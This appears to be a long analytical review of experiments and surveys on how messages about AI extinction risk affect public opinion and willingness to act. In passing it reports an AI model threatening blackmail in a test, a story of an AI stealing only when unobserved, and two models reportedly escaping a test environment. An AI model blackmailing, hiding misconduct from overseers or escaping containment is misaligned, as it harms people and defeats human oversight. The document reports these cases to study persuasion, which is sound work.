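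Hou and colleagues also asked everyone to describe a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, once before reading and once after, and used a language model to count the human-like phrases. They report "strong evidence" that the Doomsday readers used more of them afterwards, but the Bayes factor they give is 2.671, which is weak or inconclusive by the thresholds in their own appendix. The tables there contain no other figure for the writing task, so unless 2.671 is a misprint, the effect remains unproven. The second picture also showed a different conversation, which may have been easier to describe in human terms. A real effect would matter a great deal to campaigners, because it would mean that warnings about AI encourage people to see it as human.

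### Verbs and motives

The main experiment leaves open whether imagining AI as human matters. Hou and colleagues didn't ask their participants what an AI might want, so their results don't show whether the plain version changed the mind that people imagined. It may not have, since readers can picture the same mind whether they are told that a model "processes" a problem or "thinks" about it. The students who watched Heider and Simmel's film saw a triangle as a bully without any words to prompt them.

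Their editing rules also remove the goals and independent action that the argument depends on. They counted language as human-like if it gave an AI goals or intentions, or described it as acting independently. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has a goal and acts on it without help. An editor following these rules would have to turn his story into one about people using a system to produce paperclips, which would remove the danger. Readers of that version might imagine a mere machine instead of a hateful person, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider that just as mistaken.

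To convey an alien motive, a text has to present the AI as an agent but give it reasons unlike a human's. A researcher could test whether readers understand the motive by giving them two stories in which an AI acts alone and kills the same people, in one because it hates them and in the other because they are in its way, and then asking why it killed them. The Doomsday articles were closer to such stories than the edited ones were, since they described AI systems that seek power and blackmail people. One comprehension question was about what Anthropic's model had threatened to do in its blackmail message, but none were about why it made the threat.

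## Randomised experiments with messages about extinction

Hou and colleagues never tested their 97 frightened readers against a group that had read something else. A randomised experiment supplies that comparison. Researchers let chance decide who reads a warning and who reads something else, or nothing, and then ask everybody the same questions. Chance spreads the young, the anxious and the already convinced fairly evenly between large groups. If the groups then answer differently by more than luck would explain, the warning made the difference:

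*effect of the message = average answer after the message − average answer in the comparison group*

Researchers usually measure a message's effect within minutes, when it is still fresh in participants' minds and nobody has argued against it. Some participants will also have guessed what the researchers hope to hear. A week later these influences are gone, so the effect will probably have shrunk. *Paper Summary*, a forum post about research by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, cites earlier findings that about half of such effects persist. None of the studies of extinction messages described below measured whether the effect lasted.

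### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

Many critics of talk about extinction complain that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation, without claiming that extinction is impossible. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument and treats it as one of three main objections in the popular media.

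Researchers can test the psychological part of this claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. One group saw five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a comparison group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

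Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed those ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
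| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
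| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if all 69 were wrong, about 3.5 of them (69 × 0.05) would pass that test by luck.

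Only one of the last seven rows is negative, whereas all seven should be if extinction talk crowded out concern about present harms. That one effect narrowly missed significance in May and turned slightly positive in the larger June experiment. In February, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of present harms. Wariness about one kind of danger may spread to others, though the February result also weakened in June.

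The results in the table are good evidence that messages about extinction don't distract individuals from other harms, at least for a few minutes. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited time to divide among dangers. Participants rated the two harms on separate scales, so they could rate both highly without choosing between them. The results are therefore compatible with critics' concerns about money and legislators' time.

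The effect on beliefs about extinction is also modest. A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is about 6% of the scale's range, and when the same people used a ten-point scale the rise was only about 3%. The clear results are for capability rather than likelihood, and someone can think that AI could destroy humanity while being fairly sure that it won't. The capability question combined capability and likelihood by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, so Hoes and Gilardi added separate questions after February.

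In the June experiment, people rated existential harms as less likely than present harms but about equal in impact. The similar impact ratings are odd if the outcome is human extinction. Perhaps people rate anything serious near the top of the scale, which leaves no room to rate extinction higher.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. None of the three main ratings measured worry. They show that people think present harms are more likely, which may well lead them to worry more about those harms, but measuring concern would require a separate question.

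### Fear, hope and a mixture

For a dissertation, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article on AI risk, and a comparison group read none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors used them or because they got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

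The fearful article raised people's ratings of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 2% of the comparison group rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people compared with 27. The share who rated the risk "extremely low" was a third as large among readers of the fearful article as in the comparison group.

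Policy answers followed a different pattern. Johanna asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher in all three article groups than in the comparison group. It was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. An automatic summary on the forum where Johanna posted the results nevertheless presented the hopeful article's lead as a real effect, stating that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest after the fearful article.

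Johanna has a plausible explanation. Frightened people were more likely to support regulation, but the hopeful article made up for producing less fear because its readers found it more credible and thought regulation would work. But someone who feels hopeful may see less need for a six-month halt. The experiment randomly assigned articles, not feelings or trust, so cause and effect could partly be reversed. People who already liked regulation may have found an article about successful safety work easier to believe.

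Johanna asks readers to treat the results with some caution because the study tested too many things in a single summer without firm hypotheses. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that each emotion had only one article. The fearful article may have had a better example or a clearer opening, and a second fearful article might have done worse than the hopeful one. The experiment does support the conclusions that an article that takes a few minutes to read can raise the perceived risk of extinction, and that it need not be relentlessly frightening to raise support for regulation.

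Researchers at Georgia State University tested the effect of tone with a larger American sample in May 2024. All participants, including a comparison group, first read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read about 400 words on the benefits of AI for work, health, education and safety. Another read an article of similar length about the risks in the same areas, such as lost writing skills and more surveillance.

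On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on daily life by 0.80, and the article on benefits raised them by half as much, 0.40. The article on risks also lowered support for further AI development by 0.67, but it raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. These effects are much clearer than those Bingaman and colleagues got from a single sentence, as one would expect from a whole article.

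The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read. This filtered impatient people out of every group except the comparison group, which partly undid the random assignment. The article was also mainly about everyday harms, so the experiment can't show how an argument about extinction would affect readers.

### News items and the people who watched them

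The Existential Risk Observatory tested the effects of real journalism. In its first study, from December 2022, 500 Americans and Dutch people answered questions before and after reading or watching one of ten items. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by about 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

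The study also asked people to list three events that could cause extinction. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants moved AI up their list afterwards or added it. This is weak evidence of a gain in salience, because anybody who has just watched a programme about AI wiping out humanity will think of AI when asked what might cause extinction. Asking the question a month later would give better evidence.

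Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x risk in the news*, a follow-up in April 2023, gave each of seven items to 50 Americans and added a question about concern. The results differed between two outcomes that campaigners often treat as one.

| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
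| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's Time article raised people's estimates almost three times as much as the other Time article, but both raised concern equally. The Fox News video raised the average estimate a lot but concern only a little. A few very high answers can pull up an average, and the typical viewer's estimate changed much less.

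The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets persuade better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items differed in other ways too. A commenter on the first study noted that its successful CNN video was mostly an interview with the film-maker James Barrat, and thought his smooth delivery was a more likely reason for its success than reputation. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show the same article under different logos.

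Neither study had a comparison group, so neither is a randomised test of whether a warning works. People may give a higher number the second time because they can guess the item's purpose. With 50 people per item, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the difference between The Economist's 52% rate of "increased awareness" and Yudkowsky's 48% could be due to chance. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and a commenter on *Paper Summary* warned that its American users are unusually liberal and educated.

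Participants' answers before they saw any of the items may be the more useful finding. The share who named AI among their three extinction threats was 6.9% in December 2022 and still only 12.3% in April 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. The Observatory reports this as growth of 178%, but the second figure is 1.78 times the first, so the growth is 78%.

### One victim or a statistic

Charities have long known that people give more readily to one named child than to a million hungry children. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, that tested whether warnings about AI also have more effect when they focus on one person. Its 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. One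 version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave the scale of the problem in numbers.

Concern rose after every story, and it was higher after those with a single victim. The difference was just 0.06 points, however. An effect that small can be real in a sample of nearly 1,800 and still make no practical difference to a campaign. Participants also found the stories about individuals more vivid. In the statistical analysis, vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero. (A caption in the write-up has the groups the wrong way round and says that the individual stories were *less* vivid.)

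This approach is hard to apply to extinction because everyone would be a victim, though a writer can invent a specific victim for something that hasn't happened. According to the write-up, the most compelling story was the only one set in the future, about a nerve agent designed by AI.

The same write-up also gives advice that the experiment didn't test. It quotes a puzzle about asking an AI to make a strawberry identical to another down to the cells, and suggests replacing it with the image of AIs that earn money, rent more hardware and grow into a population of billions. None of Ward's stories contained either. The growing population is easier to picture, but it illustrates a different step of the argument. It shows how a machine might gain power, while the strawberry puzzle is about how hard it is to give a machine exactly the goal you intend.

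### Asking for the same number twice

Few people have thought about the probability of extinction before a survey asks them about it, so their answers are unstable, as AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows. For this study, Katja Grace and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, asking how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each participant then read one of eleven arguments and answered again.

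In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer before and after reading, 20% went up and 15% went down. The average answer was already high before reading, at 24% (the median was 11%), and the average rise was 1.3%. People gave lower answers when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem like reasonable answers.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that began with the same line about AI threatening humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. A reader reasonably suggested that it probably was a compelling argument about music. A high rating for persuasiveness doesn't show that anyone has become more worried about extinction, since one participant gave an argument four out of five and lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

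In the first round, every argument came with counterarguments, and the effect reversed. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve didn't change them. Only 40 people took part, but this may be the most important result for campaigners, because audiences outside an experiment will also hear the other side. None of the other studies included counterarguments.

The argument from expert opinion ranked last for raising estimates. It told people that experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, for example 5%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that someone who starts at 20% has a good reason to lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5%. Citing experts can therefore reassure people who were already more worried than the experts. The main round had about 45 people per argument,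 so repeating the survey could easily change the exact ranking.

### Experiments too small to settle much

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports far larger effects from a pilot with 100 people. After about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% were more supportive of regulation. Wilson concludes that public opinion is highly open to influence.

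The questions make this result almost inevitable. Wilson asked people whether the reading had changed their concern, rather than measuring it before and after. They could choose "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned". There was no comparison group, and twenty participants were Wilson's friends and family. In the AI Impacts survey, people gave a number twice, and only a fifth gave a higher one the second time. The two surveys asked about different things, but much of the gap probably comes from asking people whether they had been persuaded.

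A forum user ran two better-designed but even smaller experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans. In one, participants worked through whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligence, and most eventually decided on nobody. In the other, they played a US president deciding whether to attack China after a breakthrough in AI. Neither exercise significantly changed support for international cooperation, but this is weak evidence that they have no effect, because an experiment with 20 people in each of two groups can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The As-If Machine, which had people write stories about risks in their own lives, raised closeness by less than half that amount compared with an expert's story. Participants' average agreement that no country should control superintelligence alone also started above 6 out of 7, which left hardly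 any room for it to rise.

Specialists may be harder to persuade than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) recruited 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. Each got one of three warnings or a neutral Wired article about stopping malicious uses of AI. The warnings were an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and only 87 people continued past the reading. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

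The largest gap in the research concerns video. The main evidence that videos are more effective than articles comes from the Observatory's groups of 50, and it had no neutral video for comparison. The experiments published in 2026 don't fill this gap, because Hou and colleagues mainly studied human-like wording and the German experiments in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* tested how people judge AI as a source of scientific information. No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to watch either a video about extinction or a neutral one and then questioned them again weeks later.

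The existing results may also be out of date. The main tests of extinction messages with the public took place before Jacob Coxon's resignation was widely reported in the autumn of 2026. A warning may have less effect on people who have heard it before, but people who have used a capable AI may find it easier to believe than participants did in 2023.

### Which messages explain the motive

Few of the messages in these experiments contain Bostrom's argument, although the experiments are often grouped together as tests of "AI risk messaging". A message can explain why a machine would harm people without hating them, assert or depict the danger, or tell readers that eminent people are worried.

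| Study | Material | What it gives the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction headlines and opening lines | An assertion of danger |
| Johanna | Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles | Danger, with misuse and loss of control as its causes |
| Existential Risk Observatory | News articles and videos | A mixture, often with well-known people giving warnings |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | Stories about victims | Depictions of harm, with nothing about an AI's own goals |
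| Georgia State University | Articles on benefits and risks | Everyday gains and harms |
| AI Impacts | Ten arguments and a dummy | Several explanations, including one about goals, and one appeal to experts |
| Field | Three warnings and a neutral article | An explanation, a general warning and a scenario |
| Wilson | Four short texts | Expert opinion, goals, an analogy about training and a scenario |

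Yudkowsky's article in Time is the clearest explanation among the Observatory's items, and it produced the largest average rise in estimates. It includes the old line about an AI using people's atoms, but it also says flatly that everyone on Earth will die and calls for a worldwide shutdown, so nobody can tell which of these caused the rise.

Only AI Impacts and Wilson included both an explanation of goals and an appeal to experts in the same survey. In AI Impacts' explanation, set out in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, people will build AIs that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the AIs competent enough to get their way. This explanation raised estimates less than arguments about human affairs going wrong, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe or events moving too fast. That fits the older research on how people see minds.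 Audiences already know that people do terrible things with powerful tools, but they need a new kind of agent explained to them first.

Wilson scored each answer from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned". The text on goals came last, with an average of 1.24, and the expert text scored 1.52. The two surveys therefore gave conflicting results about experts, and the explanation of goals did not do best in either. Wilson had found that explaining instrumental goals worked well in conversation with people who thought AI was just a machine. The printed version may have done less well because it can't respond to a reader's particular doubts, as a friend can in conversation. The text also relies on genies and King Midas, so it teaches the familiar lesson about wording wishes carefully.

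Another of Wilson's texts, adapted from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is about training. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth a trillion dollars and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints who want to help. Others are sycophants who will do whatever wins approval, or schemers who want the company for themselves. All of them can behave well at the interview, and the child can't see their motives. Developers are in the same position when they reward an AI's outputs without being able to read its motives. *Universal Paperclips* and most paperclip stories leave training out, though the schemer in this text is very much like a human villain. The text scored 1.36.

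The highest score, 1.88, went to a story in which companies gradually lose control of their AIs. The story also includes a motive. After developers punish an AI for stealing, it learns to steal only when nobody will notice, "not out of malice", but to meet its assigned goal. The differences among Wilson's four texts were well within the range of chance, so the result doesn't show that combining this plot and motive works better.

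### Whether anyone measured understanding

AI Impacts came closest to measuring understanding when it tested arguments about extinction and asked people, "Do you understand this argument?" The question measures only whether people think they understand, since someone who mistakenly imagines a resentful robot can sincerely answer yes.

Field measured experts' familiarity with technical terms and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew the term better were a little less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but worried people could equally be more likely to read about the risks. Knowing the term is also a poor measure of understanding the idea, since 51% agreed that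 advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Hou and colleagues used their comprehension test to exclude everyone who had understood too little, so its results can't show which text people understood better.

The most direct evidence comes from research on how people define AI, not on extinction. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes asking people to define AI in their own words before and after reading a definition. At first, some called it a copy of human intelligence, a product of human programming or a kind of computation, while others described a sentient, autonomous being. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as conscious.

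Unlike a rating from 1 to 7, open answers like these can show what kind of mind a person imagines AI to have. They also show how correcting one mistake might encourage another. Someone who stops thinking of AI as sentient loses one bad reason to fear it, but if they now think of it only as something that finds patterns in data, they could find it harder than before to accept that it might pursue a goal of its own.

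## Message tests that compare extinction with nearer harms

Campaigners with one leaflet or a 30-second advert usually have to choose whether to warn people about extinction, unemployment or threats to children's safety. Two large tests have compared these warnings, and the extinction warning came last in both.

### How picks become a score

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative.

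They used MaxDiff, a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and the least compelling of a few messages. Ratings tend to bunch at the top of a scale, because someone who gives jobs five out of five can give children five as well. MaxDiff makes people choose. Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages picked at random:

*15 questions × 4 messages = 60 showings*

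*60 showings ÷ 18 messages ≈ 3.3 showings of each message*

Each participant therefore picked 15 winners and 15 losers and left the other 30 showings unchosen. That gives little evidence about any one person, but each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its losses from its wins and divide by the number of times it appeared. Here are three messages as one invented participant might have judged them:

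| Message about | Times shown | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4 | 3 | 0 | (3 − 0) ÷ 4 = +0.75 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | 1 | (1 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0 |
| Extinction | 3 | 0 | 2 | (0 − 2) ÷ 3 ≈ −0.67 |

Analysts often use a more complex statistical model, but a score of zero still means that people picked the message as best about as often as they picked it as worst.

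Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores were the most consistent, so the exact wording seemed to matter least for them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score.

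In the paper's detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The summary's description of it as the worst theme "across all demographics" is therefore a little too strong.

Three sentences are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. One mental health message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, but this one sentence changed its theme's result considerably.

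### Last place and no effect

In every MaxDiff question, the reader picks the most and least compelling messages, so some messages must end up with negative scores however good they all are. Suppose a message about jobs would raise a reader's worry about AI by 2 points on a ten-point scale, one about children by 1.8, one about weapons by 1.5 and one about extinction by 1. Shown all four together, the reader will presumably pick extinction as the least compelling every time. It then gets the lowest possible score, even though it would have made the reader more worried. A reader unaffected by any of the messages would still have to pick one as the most compelling.

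So the ranking doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, whose extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of destroying humanity. It also fits *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, in which every story about AI harm raised concern, though some raised it more than others. The ranking matters to a campaigner with room for only one message, but testing whether talking about extinction works at all requires a comparison with giving people no message.

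The short format probably weakened the messages about extinction more than those on other themes. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages as close in length as they could, which is fair in one sense. But people already know what losing a job means, whereas Bostrom's argument takes several steps to explain, and a single sentence about extinction has to leave them out.

Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter, and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. Jobs, the theme that scored highest in the survey, may therefore bring in fewer petition signatures than its score suggests.

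### Explanations the survey didn't test

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction did poorly. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they respond by dismissing the reminder and clinging to their existing beliefs. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets people's attention, but most then push the thought away. The team adds that AI safety campaigners are unusual because such warnings did move them to act, so they may misjudge how other people will react.

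Their second reason is the public's poor grasp of exponential growth, which they also blame for doubts about *AI 2027*. In an old story, a ruler agrees to give one grain for the first square of a chessboard and twice as many for each square after that, and owes more than nine quintillion grains for the last square alone. Someone who expects AI to improve by the same amount every year won't see why anyone is in a hurry.

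Finally, people engage more easily with information that they can relate to their own lives. For example, a parent can more easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot than nanomachines taking people apart, which nobody has experienced.

All three explanations are plausible, but the participants only picked messages. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure anyone's fear of death or understanding of doubling, and they acknowledge that they inferred these causes from research on other subjects. But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, says that they "identified" three barriers. It also replaces the third with the idea that extinction leaves no survivor to root for. If one explanation can replace another so easily, the data must provide little evidence for favoring either.

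The ranking fits the first explanation, fear of death, poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also call death to mind, yet that theme ranked above inequality and mental health. When the team's focus groups talked about children, they kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the news media had linked to chatbots. Their deaths are strong reminders of mortality, and the children theme still ranked near the top. Trippenbach and colleagues also count the nuclear drama *The Day After* as a success. They attribute its success to the fact that millions of people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities, which supports the point about personal experience but makes fear of death look less important.

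Personal relevance is a better explanation, though people without children ranked the children theme second. The Michigan experiments with the As-If Machine give this explanation some independent support, since stories about participants' own lives made distant risks feel closer. A simpler explanation may be that many people didn't believe the extinction messages or couldn't see how a petition would help prevent extinction.

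### A second ranking, from Britain

The researchers had a stake in the test's result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. All three organisations do advocacy or campaigning. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications specialist from the climate movement calls the paper "a single research report arguing for one mobilisation strategy". However, Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously and say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they would have had good reason to welcome a high score for extinction.

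Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, has since got a similar result. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned experiments with eight groups of participants. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to set the strongest theme at 100, so the scores aren't percentages of people who would act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

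Messages about jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind messages about the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages, and the methods also differed, so this may be weak evidence of a difference between the two countries. Messages about extinction ranked at the bottom in both tests despite those differences, which makes that finding more dependable.

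Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. This is awkward for anyone who explains superintelligence properly, because the point of the paperclip story is that nobody in it bears anyone ill will. It's much easier to be angry with a company than with a machine doing calculations, which may be one reason people shared Jacob Coxon's accusation against his former employer.

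The forum post describes the same pattern outside experiments. About 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026, the largest yet for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in Pennsylvania, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison slightly overstates the data centre campaign's advantage, because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march. A few hundred neighbours can also realistically change a local planning decision.

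### Whether to begin with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues still want campaigners to keep extinction in mind. They hope anger over jobs and children will lead governments to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against a misaligned AI. The forum post cites a British precedent. A coroner concluded that harmful online content had contributed to the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, and the public concern that followed helped to produce the Online Safety Act. Britain later extended the Act to AI chatbots, which had hardly featured in the original campaign.

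Both sources admit that campaigning on nearer harms could go wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that a campaign about chatbots and children might end once it wins an age limit, which would not prevent a company from training a superintelligence. Campaigners can hope that supporters will move on to the larger danger, as someone who goes vegan for the environment may later come to care about the animals. But someone who joined because of an electricity bill may be satisfied if the data centre is built in another county.

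People who prefer to state the extinction risk directly also cite honesty as a reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, chose this approach in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. One reader thanked the institute for "telling it like it is" but, in the same comment, called one of Yudkowsky's arguments a cop-out.

Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist who opposes slowing AI down, reacts in much the same way in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He respects the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large British study in which the extinction message failed, and tells his readers to expect a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment instead. Message testing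 is hard to keep private, so if a campaign changes its subject after a poor result, its opponents have a reason to call it insincere.

Choosing what to say first isn't dishonest in itself. PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points* distinguishes all the group's beliefs from the few its spokespeople "lead with", as any organisation must. It is fair to call a campaigner insincere only if they would be embarrassed to have the audience read the longer list.

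The tests may also measure what people have heard so far more than what they could come to believe. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". Unfamiliar arguments work poorly as slogans and may be more persuasive to a listener who has half an hour. By talking about catastrophic risk, ControlAI's staff of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Legislators in a briefing can ask questions, unlike people reading a survey.

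Others think the extinction story does harm wherever it comes in the conversation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that people focused on existential risk raised the alarm before they had built a broad coalition to turn anxiety and anger into political action. FrameWorks Institute (2026) advises communicators to avoid both the promise that AI will make life easier and the threat of AI as "an autonomous force". It recommends describing AI as a system that people make and existing power structures shape, which should help audiences see why regulation is legitimate. But like Hou and colleagues' plain wording, this description leaves out the independent agent that the argument about superintelligence depends on.

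### A real incident in place of a warning

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups held in late July and mid-August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a single script, so researchers could see which sentences persuaded them and which put them off. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes, including extinction, and ended with six policies.

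The middle of the script failed in the first round. It argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Appeals to expert opinion had also done badly in the AI Impacts survey. A warning that a product may kill everyone also sounds odd coming from the person selling it, and a suspicious listener can easily take it for advertising.

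Engagious then replaced the three executives with an account of July's break-in at Hugging Face, which followed what Fortune (2026) described as the escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophes that had sounded like conjecture or fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

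This fits the suspicion that the extinction messages were less effective because people didn't believe them. It also fits the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners exploit this habit with examples of nearer harms. A story about a lost job makes AI seem dangerous in general, but it gives listeners no reason to think that a machine would act against its makers' wishes. A story about an AI escaping a test environment does, because the escape is a small, survivable example of the behavior they doubted.

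The evidence is slight. Engagious publishes neither the number of participants nor the dial readings, and describes the effect only as "sizable". Focus groups are good at revealing words that confuse people and objections that researchers hadn't thought of, but they can't show what share of the country would react the same way. Participants also influence one another, so a few talkative people can make a minority view look like a consensus. Recruiting only liberals and conservatives also leaves out the many Americans who call themselves neither.

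The incident was one of several changes between rounds. The second script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have made sceptics less resistant by raising their objection first. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users hadn't believed about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The new claim scored much better and may have made people more receptive to what came next. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the old or new script, so it can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the incident.

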